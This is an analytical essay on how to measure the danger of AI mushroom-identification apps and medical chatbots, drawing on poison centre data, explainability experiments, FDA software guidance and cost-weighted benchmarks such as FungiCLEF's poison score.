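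Case reports and poison centre records can't establish how often advice fails, because they don't show how many people followed advice in total. In the French figures for 2022, 31 of the meals that made people ill followed an identification by a pharmacist, 26 by a book, 19 by an app and 14 by a mycologist from a club. Pharmacists probably top this list because many more people ask them, as French authorities advise, and not because they are more dangerous than apps. The patients may also have eaten correctly identified mushrooms that were spoiled or undercooked. When mycologists examined photographs from 377 of the season's meals, 202 showed edible species.

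A growing number of cases doesn't show that the advice is getting worse. If a chatbot's error rate halves while five times as many foragers use it, its advice will lead to two and a half times as many poisonings. News coverage adds a bias, since a poisoning after AI advice is more newsworthy than one after a neighbour's advice.

These records include almost none of the benefits of AI advice, because a forager who throws away a death cap after a chatbot's warning has no reason to call a poison centre. Most of the French patients had not consulted anybody, so a chatbot that made even some people like them hesitate could prevent more poisonings than it caused, and no case report could detect this.

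### Monitoring that could measure the risk

The French questionnaire is a good basis for better records, but it needs separate codes for photo apps and chatbots, and a field for the name of the tool. Staff should also ask whether the caller already had a species in mind and would have eaten the mushrooms without the AI's answer. The Ohio man and the Wuhan parent might answer these questions very differently. Germany's new national poisoning registry, due to start in January 2026, could include the same questions.

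Poison centres would also need to save the photographs and the whole conversation. The last reply alone is not enough, because the user's own guess or an earlier mistake may have shaped it. Asking the chatbot again later may not reproduce the answer, since replies can vary and the developer may have replaced the model. Photographs of the mushrooms are often already available. French patients had them for 469 of the 1,064 foraged meals in the 2022 season, and mycologists could identify the mushrooms in 377.

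To find out whether AI raises the risk, researchers would have to compare people who fell ill with foragers who ate wild mushrooms in the same area and weeks and stayed well. They would also have to take experience into account. In this invented study of 200 foragers, AI use makes no difference to the risk:

| | Used AI, among those poisoned | Used AI, among those who stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 27 of 60 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
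| Experienced foragers | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Everyone | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

Within each level of experience, people who were poisoned and people who were not had used AI equally often. AI appears dangerous in the bottom row only because beginners use it more and also get poisoned more. The odds of having used AI in that row are 30 to 70 among the poisoned and 15 to 85 among the rest, which would suggest that AI users run about 2.4 times the risk.

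Developers could supply the missing denominator by publishing how often their chatbots judge a mushroom edible, by region and week. Suppose a chatbot does so 40,000 times in a season, and poison centres confirm four poisonings among people who received that advice. That is one poisoning per 10,000 answers. But if the centres hear of only half the cases, and only a quarter of the users eat the mushrooms, the risk is one in 1,250 meals. Usage figures would therefore need to be combined with a survey of what users did after getting the advice.

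Developers could check for errors without waiting for anyone to fall ill, by taking a random sample of real conversations in which their chatbot called a mushroom edible and paying mycologists to check the photographs. Public Citizen wants companies to measure and disclose error rates before release, and this audit would show whether those rates are accurate for real users. The mycologists would have to report separately the mushrooms they could not identify, because if a photograph hides the cup of a death cap, they may be as unable to recognize it as the chatbot.

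## Whether users can check the advice

A developer's audit can find errors in a chatbot's past answers, but it comes too late for someone about to cook something the chatbot has wrongly identified as edible. That person can avoid acting on the mistake only if they, or somebody they ask, notice it before the meal. Their chances of noticing depend on how easily the advice can be checked.

### The parts of a check

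Verifiability has five parts, and evaluators could assess each separately:

- Existence: whether any test can tell right advice from wrong.
- Ability: the share of users who get the right result when they carry out the test.
- Cost: the time, money and effort the test takes, compared with what the advice is worth to the user.
- Timing: whether the result arrives before the harm.
- Independence: the share of the first adviser's errors that the test catches, which will be small if both go wrong in the same cases.

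The table scores four kinds of advice, using the most obvious check for each.

| | Restaurant tip | Computer code | Wild mushroom | Medicine dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a test exist? | Yes, a meal there | Yes, running it on cases with known answers | Yes, an expert's inspection or a laboratory test | Yes, the leaflet or a pharmacist |
| Can the user perform it? | Yes | Programmers can, others only partly | Very few can | Most can |
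| What does it cost? | The price of a meal | Minutes to hours | Often a trip, sometimes a day's wait | A few minutes |
| Does the result come before the harm? | No, but the harm is a bad dinner | Yes, if the user tries it on a copy first | Yes, if nobody eats until then | Yes, if the user asks before the first dose |
| Is it independent? | Yes | Yes, unless the same AI wrote the tests | Yes, if the expert handles the mushroom | Yes |

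These scores are judgements about typical cases. Code that gives the right answers can still contain a security flaw that ordinary tests won't reveal, and someone who needs insulin before a meal has little time to check the dose.

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a weakness in one part can make the whole check useless. Suppose an inspector would catch 99 of every 100 mushrooms that an AI wrongly calls edible, but only 5 users in 100 take their mushrooms to an inspector. Inspection then prevents about 5% of the poisonings that would otherwise occur. More inspection points could raise that share much more than better inspectors could. The Japanese man who ate tsukiyotake, for example, asked an AI only after he had failed to find an expert.

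### Credence goods

Buyers can judge some qualities of a product before they pay, such as the colour of a coat, and others once they use it, such as the taste of tinned fish. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind, credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after normal use. In one of their examples, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same afterwards whether it was diseased or healthy, and so can't tell whether the operation was necessary. Economists now call products and services with such qualities credence goods.

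The name of a mushroom is a good example of advice that users cannot check, because someone who eats a different edible bolete from the one named will probably never find out. Users would find out if the mushroom were a death cap, because eating it would make them ill.

An app's miss rate is also close to a credence quality, meaning one that users cannot judge even after using the product. Suppose one picked mushroom in 2,000 is deadly, and a forager asks an app about 200 mushrooms over several years. The chance that at least one of them is deadly is about 10%. About nine in ten such foragers would therefore learn nothing from experience about how the app handles deadly species, however carefully they tracked its answers.

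The comparison is also weaker on motive. Darby and Karni wrote about sellers who profit from the repairs or treatments they recommend. An app maker gains nothing from a poisoning, but it may still gain from giving quick, definite answers, because customers who can't judge accuracy have to choose an app for some other reason. That could push developers towards overconfident apps even if no one intends fraud.

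### What laypeople know about mushrooms

Users might catch some of an app's mistakes if they knew the local mushrooms themselves. *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills* reports an online survey of 747 adults in Germany, who had to name 12 native fungi from colour photographs and judge whether they were edible. On average, participants correctly named only two of the 12 (16.7%), even though the genus alone counted as correct. About a quarter could not identify any.

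Their score of 36% for edibility makes them look more reckless than they were, because they could also answer "unknown", and someone who admits to not knowing may well leave the mushroom alone. When they gave a definite answer, they were right 72.8% of the time, which implies that they gave one only about half the time.

The definite answers are more worrying. When participants gave one about a poisonous or inedible species, they called it edible 28.6% of the time. The poisonous or inedible group includes species such as the bitter bolete, which is unpleasant but not deadly, so this figure is not a miss rate for deadly mushrooms. For the death cap, 67.9% of participants were either wrong or unsure. Because that figure includes people who were unsure, it doesn't support the claim in the study's discussion section that two-thirds judged the death cap edible.

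Experience helped only a little. People who had collected mushrooms, 45% of the sample, identified more species, but all the factors in the researchers' model together explained less than 9% of the variation in scores. Serious foragers may be better at identification than these results suggest, because the survey grouped them with people who had picked mushrooms only once. Participants might also have done better with real mushrooms than with photographs.

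Still, checking a name is easier than coming up with one, so an app could help these users by telling them which features to look for, as a good field guide does.

### Mushroom hunting with an AI's explanations

A team in Austria ran several experiments on whether explanations help users catch an AI's mistakes. In one, reported in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt. An AI app classified a picture of each mushroom, and the participants had to pick only the edible ones.

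The experiment had four groups. Some participants saw explanations with the app's answers, and others saw only the answers. Within each of these groups, some also received a lesson on how the AI worked. One type of explanation highlighted the parts of the picture that had most influenced the classification, and the other showed example photographs for comparison.

People who saw explanations made better decisions, and their trust in the app better matched its reliability. The lesson on AI had no detectable effect. Prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI had no detectable effect on performance either, which is surprising if the explanations worked by helping people apply what they knew. Perhaps the explanations mostly helped people compare pictures, which needs little expertise.

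The team repeated the experiment with 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival, who played the game on tablets while walking through an artificial indoor forest. Explanations again improved their decisions, the more important outcome for a forager, but this time had no significant effect on trust. *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers* (Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues, 2023), an overview of the project, concludes that visual explanations can make trust more appropriate and thereby improve decisions. The festival result casts some doubt on that mechanism, since decisions improved without a clear change in trust. The trust measurements may be part of the problem. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for often measuring trust with general ratings that have no link to how well the AI performs.

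The type of explanation matters too. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared three types among 501 participants:

- Heat maps showed which areas of the photograph had influenced the AI.
- Nearest-neighbour examples showed the known photographs that the AI treated as most similar to the new one.
- Concept explanations described the visual features that the network had responded to.

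The nearest-neighbour examples improved decisions the most. Heat maps are a well-established method, but they helped less than many people would expect. The effects varied between mushrooms. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or to trust a correct one.

This is a serious limitation for deadly lookalikes. If an app mistakes a death cap photographed from above for an edible grisette, the most similar photographs of grisettes will probably look very like the user's picture and so support the mistake. An app could do better by showing the death cap alongside the grisette and asking for a picture of the base of the stem. A chatbot's written reasons can also mislead, as ChatGPT's did when it ruled out poison hemlock.

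The experiments were also games, so a bad decision made nobody ill. Real foragers might be more careful, or hunger might make them take more risks. In experiments on other tasks, people given explanations have usually done only slightly better than people given the AI's answer alone, and studies with a higher risk of bias have tended to report larger gains. The gains may be more dependable for specialists. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that factory workers and radiologists did better when the AI's output came with an explanation. A radiologist can judge whether a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows disease, but if the AI highlights part of a mushroom, a beginner may not know what that means.

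### Chatbots and patients

A large medical trial shows how much good advice can be lost when people consult a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about becoming ill at home. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

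The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the AI models behind the chatbots.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
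| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The right condition got lost at two points. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations, far less often than when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. A forager's photograph can also leave out necessary information.

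Second, users could not tell which suggestions were correct. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

Some users had better methods than others. Two appear to have treated the chatbot like a person, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have held back some details to test the chatbot's suggestions against them, which is a small independent check. A forager could do something similar by asking what the base of the stem should look like before digging it up.

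Most users could not have spotted the worst failure. Two participants sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and each participant saw only their own answer.

The models date from 2024, and current ones would score higher on their own. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether such gains would help users or only widen the gap between the models' scores and the users'. A newer chatbot that asked better questions might recover much of the missing information. The participants were also reading about invented symptoms, so they may have been less attentive than people who felt ill.

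Developers can't find these problems by having AI play the patient. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did.

### Why a second chatbot is a weak check

Asking a second chatbot catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first chatbot is asked to identify 1,000 deadly mushrooms and calls 50 of them edible, a miss rate of 5%. If the second chatbot has the same miss rate and its errors are unrelated to the first one's, it will also miss two or three of those 50. If it has the same overall miss rate but misses 60% of the mushrooms the first one missed, both chatbots will miss 30.

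Two chatbots' errors are likely to overlap. Both usually get the same photograph, so if the picture hides the cup of a death cap, neither can see it. Their developers may have trained them on many of the same public pictures. Some species are also harder than others for nearly every model. Quesma's models gave the fool's funnel an edible name 49% of the time, so even if two models' errors were unrelated, both would give it an edible name about 24% of the time. They might name different edible mushrooms, but a user can take that as agreement, as the Japanese case showed.

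If an app identifies a mushroom as a parasol, a forager who searches the web for that name will find pages confirming that parasols are edible. The search doesn't check the app's identification, which is where a fatal error is more likely. Searching for the parasol's dangerous lookalikes would be more useful, provided the forager then compares them with the mushroom itself.

Still, a second answer can be useful when it disagrees with the first, as it did in the hemlock case. A forager could refuse to eat any mushroom that either chatbot warns against, without treating their agreement that it is edible as permission to eat it. If the first chatbot calls a mushroom edible, asking a second under this rule adds danger only if their agreement gives the forager false confidence.

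Inspection by a trained pharmacist or mycologist is a much stronger check, mainly because it adds evidence. Public Citizen's report on apps, which Gizmodo quotes, stresses that it is important to see, smell and touch mushrooms in person. An inspector who sees the whole basket can find a death cap that the forager did not photograph.

A mycologist who sees only the forager's photograph provides a weaker check. Telling the inspector the app's answer could also weaken the check by influencing their judgement. Inspectors also make mistakes, or at least can't prevent every illness, as the French records for 2022 show.

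### How a better app can cause more deaths

If users can't tell when an app is wrong, they may decide how much to rely on it from its general reputation. An improvement in accuracy can then make them drop other precautions. Whether this leads to more deaths depends on a simple product:

poisonings = deadly mushrooms shown to the app × miss rate × share of users who eat on its word alone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old app gives the right verdict on 80% of deadly mushrooms and 80% of harmless ones, and that a new version raises both figures to 95%. Each deadly mushroom belongs to a different user. For now, assume that users who don't rely on the app either throw the mushroom away or take it to an expert who recognises it.

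| | Old app | New app |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly mushrooms shown to the app | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 5% |
| Users who eat on its word alone | 10% | 60% |
| Poisonings | 20 | 30 |
| Deaths, if 10% of the poisoned die | 2 | 3 |

The miss rate fell to a quarter of what it was, but reliance rose sixfold, so poisonings rose by half. With these miss rates, the new app causes more poisonings than the old one whenever reliance grows more than fourfold. If a better app attracts new foragers, the number of deadly mushrooms shown to it could also grow.

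People who don't rely on an app won't necessarily be careful. Many would guess or trust a neighbour, and a better app could replace those worse guesses. In the example, 500 more people rely on the new app than on the old one. If more than 10 of them, or 2%, would otherwise have eaten their deadly mushroom on a guess, the new app reduces total poisonings. If 15% would have done so, the old app and the guesses would together have caused 95 poisonings, compared with 30 under the new app.

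The effect of a better mushroom app depends on what its new users would have done without it. Some might have guessed, since many French patients in 2022 had consulted no book, app or expert before eating. The definite answers in the German survey suggest that people who guess will often call a poisonous mushroom edible.

However, 34% of all participants in the German survey said they had never collected mushrooms because they lacked the knowledge. These people currently run no risk from their own foraging, but an app that seems to supply the missing knowledge could lead them to start, as the Ohio man said his phone did. A better app could therefore protect careless foragers while endangering people who used to stay away, and its average accuracy would not show which effect was larger.

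### The American test for medical software

US law treats software differently depending on whether a professional can check it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some programs that support medical decisions if they meet four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The fourth requires developers to intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

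To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also show which facts about the patient it relied on and point out anything missing or unexpected. Developers should put the most important information first, because too much detail can prevent a proper review.

Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the professional probably won't have time for the review. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which time pressure makes worse. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the software did not prompt them.

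Software that gives such recommendations to patients or their caregivers counts as a device, even if the recommendations come with good explanations, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. There is also a practical case for this distinction. In the guidance's examples of exempt software, the professional has enough time and training to understand the clinical guidelines or studies behind the recommendation. Most patients don't have that training.

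*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. The program counts as a device because it isn't meant for a professional and because it supports an urgent decision. Software that counts as a device can still be allowed, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some types that it considers low-risk.

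An ordinary mushroom app probably falls outside these rules, because it identifies food and doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. A hospital tool that identified a poisoned patient's mushroom from a snapshot might fall under them, because software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption. The FDA treats a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if someone took it for another reason.

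The test's weakness is that it concentrates on what developers intend and disclose. Developers may need to test whether professionals can carry out the review, but only in some cases. Training does not guarantee that they can. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a chatbot diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the chatbot alone. A reviewer who overrules correct advice can do harm, but if the advice is that a mushroom is edible, the forager loses only a meal.

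In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency considers in its discussion paper how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. To judge independence, regulators would need to look beyond who makes the final decision. A chatbot that only advises a patient may seem to act with little independence, but if the patient can't check the advice, the chatbot has in effect made the decision.

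*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety of the devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. If doctors can't reasonably evaluate these tools, the case for holding developers responsible is even stronger when the user is a forager using a phone.

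## Why average accuracy misleads, and what to measure instead

Users can rarely catch a bad answer, so someone has to measure how dangerous an adviser is before people rely on it. Developers and reviewers usually report accuracy, the share of questions the adviser answers correctly. But accuracy is a poor measure of how many deaths an adviser causes, and the more accurate of two advisers can cause more deaths.

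### Deaths per question

An evaluator can estimate the deaths an adviser will cause by taking one species at a time and multiplying four numbers:

deaths per question = sum over all species of (share of questions about that species × chance of an edible verdict × chance that the user then eats it × case fatality)

Case fatality is zero for a harmless species, so only deadly species add to the sum. If a family shares the meal, the evaluator must also multiply the sum by the number of people who eat it.

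Accuracy is a similar sum with fewer factors:

accuracy = sum over all species of (share of questions about that species × chance of a right answer)

Every wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount, whether it confuses two edible boletes or identifies a death cap as an edible parasol. Accuracy doesn't account for how likely the user is to eat the mushroom or how often that kind of poisoning kills. An adviser would have the same accuracy whether its users ate everything it called edible or never ate a wild mushroom.

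A species can rank high on one of the four factors and low on another. Quesma's models, for example, gave the fool's funnel the name of an edible species 49% of the time and the death cap 17% of the time. Suppose that one question in 1,000 is about each species, that half the users eat the mushroom after an edible verdict, and that the poison kills 10% of people who eat a death cap and 1% of those who eat a fool's funnel. These assumed figures give 8.5 deaths per million questions from death caps and about 2.5 from fool's funnels, so a developer who started with the species with the higher error rate would be working on the one that causes fewer deaths.

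The chance that the user eats the mushroom is the hardest factor to measure, and it probably depends on which wrong name the adviser gives. Users may be more likely to eat a mushroom if they are told it is a "parasol mushroom" than if they are given the Latin name of an obscure edible species.

### A 95% tool and an 80% tool

In a hypothetical comparison, users send 100,000 mushroom photographs to each of two tools. One per cent of the photographs show deadly species, and the rest show mushrooms that are edible or at worst unpleasant. Half the users who are told that a deadly mushroom is edible eat it, and a tenth of those who eat it die.

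| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95% | 80% |
| Deadly specimens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| Edible verdicts on deadly specimens | 100 | 5 |
| Expected deaths | 5 | 0.25 |

Tool B makes four times as many errors as tool A but causes one-twentieth as many deaths. Only 100 of A's 5,000 errors are dangerous. Correcting the other 4,900 would raise A's accuracy to 99.9% without preventing any of the five deaths it causes.

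If A calls 60,000 mushrooms edible, one in 600 of them belongs to a deadly species. A forager who ate 30 of these mushrooms would have about a 5% chance of eating at least one that is deadly.

The 1% base rate is also an assumption, so the next table varies it. The table also assumes that A classifies the other 90% of deadly specimens correctly and that each tool handles each kind of mushroom the same way at every base rate.

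| Share of photographs that are deadly | Deaths with A | Deaths with B | A's edible verdicts that are deadly | A's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.025 | About 1 in 6,000 | 95.0% |
| 1% | 5 | 0.25 | 1 in 600 | 95.0% |
| 5% | 25 | 1.25 | About 1 in 116 | 94.8% |

From the first row to the last, deaths rise fiftyfold while A's accuracy falls by a quarter of a percentage point. A causes 20 times as many deaths as B in every row, so an evaluator can tell which tool is more dangerous without knowing the base rate. The evaluator does need the base rate to judge whether either tool is safe enough to release.

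### What the common scores hide

Researchers who build mushroom classifiers report several scores besides accuracy. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark, or standard test, that uses many of them. The benchmark contains about 350,000 sightings from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a public recording project, with names that experts have checked.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model's first suggestion is right. The best model in the paper reached 75.3%. That figure does not show whether the model misidentified the other quarter mostly as other poisonous species or mostly as edible ones.

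Top-3 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct name is among the first three. The same model scored 86.7% on this measure, so the correct name came second or third for about 11% of the photographs. If a photograph showed a death cap and the model listed two edible species above it, the answer would still count as right, much as in Common's lenient scoring.

Macro-averaged F1 gives rare species as much weight as common ones, which is useful because a deadly species may be rare. For each species, precision is the share of photographs given that name that really show the species, and recall is the share of photographs of the species that get the right name. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and the macro average is the mean over all species. The best model had 75.3% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 44.5%, which shows that it did much worse on many rare species. However,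 because the test covers more than 2,300 species, macro F1 would fall by only about 0.04 percentage points if a model went from identifying every death cap perfectly to never identifying one.

The area under the curve, or AUC, suits tools that give each mushroom a danger score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deadly specimen gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Two invented tools can both have an AUC of 95% and be very different in use:

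- The first tool scores 95% of deadly specimens above every harmless one, but scores the other 5% below every harmless one. It can catch that last 5% only by calling every mushroom dangerous.
- The second tool scores every deadly specimen above 95% of the harmless ones and below the rest. It can catch all the deadly specimens at the price of false alarms on 5% of the harmless ones.

Picek and colleagues tested whether models could tell species in their training data from species missing from it, and found a case where the model with the higher AUC did worse on a strict requirement. One model had an AUC of 83.9% and another 74.5%. When both had to get 95% of one group right, the first got only 27.7% of the other group right, while the second got 36.9%.

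### Contests that charge more for the dangerous error

A better score can penalize dangerous errors more heavily. FungiCLEF, a mushroom identification contest that used photographs from the Danish atlas, did this in 2023 and 2024. Calling a poisonous mushroom edible added 100 penalty points, calling an edible one poisonous added 1, and any other answer added none, even if the species name was wrong. The poison score was the average penalty over all sightings in the test. Another track scored species errors alone, and a third added the two scores.

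The 2023 results come from Picek, Šulc and colleagues, in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*:

| Team | Wrong species | Poisonous called edible | Edible called poisonous | Poison cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meng18 | 24.9% | 5.31% | 2.05% | 0.153 |
| stefanwolf | 41.7% | 6.73% | 2.56% | 0.194 |
| word2vector | 38.0% | 9.73% | 2.48% | 0.268 |
| SSSAMMMM | 46.7% | 15.49% | 2.36% | 0.412 |

One team won on every score, but ranking by poison cost swapped second and third place. A later paragraph in the overview reverses the table's two middle columns, putting the rate of poisonous mushrooms called edible at 2–2.5%. The table is right, because its version fits the costs of all four teams if about 2.5% of the sightings were poisonous. With the columns reversed, each team's cost would require a different share of poisonous sightings.

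By the same arithmetic, if both kinds of mistake had carried a 1-point penalty, the bottom three teams would have tied, with mistakes on about 2.7% of sightings. The tie would have concealed that SSSAMMMM called poisonous mushrooms edible more than twice as often as stefanwolf did.

*Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, by Picek, Šulc and Matas, reports a different winner for each of the competition's three tracks, which weighted errors differently. Jack Etheredge had the lowest species error, at 24.0%. The team upupup had the lowest poison cost, at 0.072, but came fifth on species error, at 37.7%. IES had the best combined score and was the official winner. The team that came second on species error was less than three percentage points behind Etheredge but had nearly five times Etheredge's poison cost.

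Those comparisons are slightly imprecise, because a team's best result on each track could come from a different entry. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) allows a cleaner comparison because it reports both scores for single models. The winning IES entry identified 70.8% of the sightings correctly and had a poison cost of 0.070. A model that Chiu and colleagues finished after the contest identified 79.0% correctly, but its poison cost was more than twice as high, at 0.165. This is a milder version of the difference between tools A and B.

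IES added a rule that stopped its model from naming an edible species when there was a significant chance the mushroom was poisonous. Such a rule lowers accuracy by turning some right answers into wrong ones, but it prevents some of the most dangerous mistakes. An ordinary technique for raising accuracy can also raise the poison cost. When Chiu and colleagues averaged the outputs of two classifiers, accuracy rose from 75.0% for their best single classifier to 78.0%, but the poison cost rose from 0.322 to 0.385.

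The 2024 contest is still the latest to specifically penalise confusing poisonous species with edible ones. The 2025 contest, on rare species, ranked 74 teams by top-5 accuracy. The winner scored 78.9%, and second and third place would have changed under top-1 accuracy (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025, *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025*). The 2026 programme of CLEF, the conference that hosted the contests, has five wildlife tasks, none on fungi.

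FungiTastic includes the 100-to-1 cost ratio in one of its scores, but the paper's baseline results are for other tasks. The benchmark's documentation, *Cost-sensitive Classification*, lists mobile identification for foragers as a use. Evaluators can set their own costs and test today's chatbots on the benchmark without a new dataset.

### Whether 100 to 1 is enough

If errors are weighted 100 to 1, calling one poisonous mushroom edible counts the same as calling 100 edible ones poisonous. A tool then scores best by calling a mushroom edible whenever the chance that it is poisonous is below about 1%. Few people would eat a mushroom that had a 1% chance of being a death cap.

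The implied value of a life is also very low. Suppose users are equally likely to eat any mushroom the AI calls edible, and a tenth of those who eat a deadly one die. The ratio then equates one death with 1,000 lost meals. If a meal of wild mushrooms is worth €10, the ratio values a life at €10,000. A society willing to spend €5 million to prevent a death would need a ratio of 50,000 to 1 for deadly species.

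But most mushrooms that count as poisonous in these tests would not kill anyone. FungiTastic has a single yes-or-no label for toxicity, and it labels inedible species as poisonous because they can also make people ill. If one in 50 of the specimens labeled poisonous were deadly, the deaths alone would justify an average ratio of 1,000 to 1, but if only one in 1,000 were, they would justify 50 to 1. So 100 to 1 is far too low for a death cap and may be too high for a bolete that only tastes bitter.

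A higher ratio would not have changed the order of the teams in 2023, because dangerous errors already made up at least 87% of every team's poison cost. But it could change how teams build their models, because a team training for a ratio of 100 to 1 has much less reason to make its model cautious than one training for 50,000 to 1. Evaluators could also replace the single ratio with a separate penalty for each species, based on its case fatality. The score would then be close to the formula for deaths per question, with only the chance of eating left to measure.

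### Testing mostly on deadly lookalikes

A random sample of foragers' photographs contains too few deadly mushrooms to measure a miss rate reliably. If one mushroom in 2,000 is deadly, a test of 10,000 photographs will contain about five deadly specimens. Public datasets can also have very few photographs of rare species. *Danish Fungi 2020* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset with 1,913 photographs of the most common species and 31 of the rarest. The test set contains about a tenth of each species' photographs, so it has three of the rarest.

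Evaluators can solve this by oversampling, which means deliberately including far more deadly specimens than foragers would find. They then measure the share of edible verdicts for each group of species and reweight the results, which means adjusting them to match how often each group turns up in the field. Here is an invented test of 2,000 photographs:

| | Death caps | Destroying angels | Harmless species |
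|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in the test | 600 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Edible verdicts in the test | 12 (2%) | 10 (5%) | 1,080 (90%) |
| Share of photographs in the field | 0.04% | 0.01% | 99.95% |
| Edible verdicts per million field photographs | 8 | 5 | 899,550 |

In the test, 22 of the 1,102 "edible" verdicts are on deadly mushrooms, or one in 50. In the field, 13 in about 900,000 are, or one in 69,000. Publishing the test rate as the risk to users would overstate that risk more than a thousandfold.

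The evaluator can also reuse the miss rates for other places and seasons by changing only the third row, without new photographs. If rain raised the deadly share to 2%, with the same mix of death caps and destroying angels, about one "edible" verdict in 1,700 would be on a deadly mushroom. The shares of different mushrooms normally change with the seasons. Picek and colleagues show that Danish recorders hardly ever report *Boletus*, the genus that includes the cep, in January, but report *Exidia*, a genus of jelly fungi, mostly in cold weather.

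Reweighting by species corrects only for how common each species is. If the death caps in the test are all full-grown and photographed from the side, while foragers photograph young buttons from above, the 2% miss rate will be too low however the species are weighted. The test therefore needs young, damaged and badly photographed specimens, preferably from real questions. It also needs plenty of edible lookalikes. A tool that warned about anything with a white stem and a greenish cap would miss few death caps, but the test would reveal its false alarms only if it included edible species that fit that description.

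The field shares are also a weak point. The Danish records show which mushrooms volunteers chose to photograph, and the FungiTastic paper acknowledges that collectors favour some species. Foragers who ask a chatbot whether a mushroom is safe to eat will ask about a different mix of species. A developer's own question logs would be a better source, once mycologists had identified the mushrooms in a sample of them.

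### Harm scores in medicine

Medical advice is a good test of whether ordinary benchmarks predict harm, because researchers have measured both benchmark scores and harm for the same AI models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. For each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, three physicians rated how much harm would result from taking it if it was inappropriate or omitting it if it was appropriate. The researchers then compared the models' recommendations with those ratings.

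The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22% of the cases, and the best did so in about 9%. In a 2026 version of the study with newer systems, the range was 2.9% to 24.6%. These figures come from ratings of advice on selected, slightly puzzling cases, so they don't show how many patients would be harmed in practice.

Safety correlated with some ordinary scores. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Correlations of that size leave about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. Safety had no significant correlation with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The study covered only 31 models, so it could have missed a modest correlation, but a developer still can't treat exam results as a measure of harm. Newer or larger models weren't reliably safer either.

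The ranking also depended on how harm was scored. For comparison, the researchers included an imaginary adviser that only ever offered reassurance. It made 29 severe errors in the 100 cases, fewer than the worst models, which made about 40. But its errors were spread over more patients, so it did worse than every model on the share of cases with at least one severe error. That share seems more relevant to a patient, because a second potentially fatal piece of advice adds little to the harm of the first.

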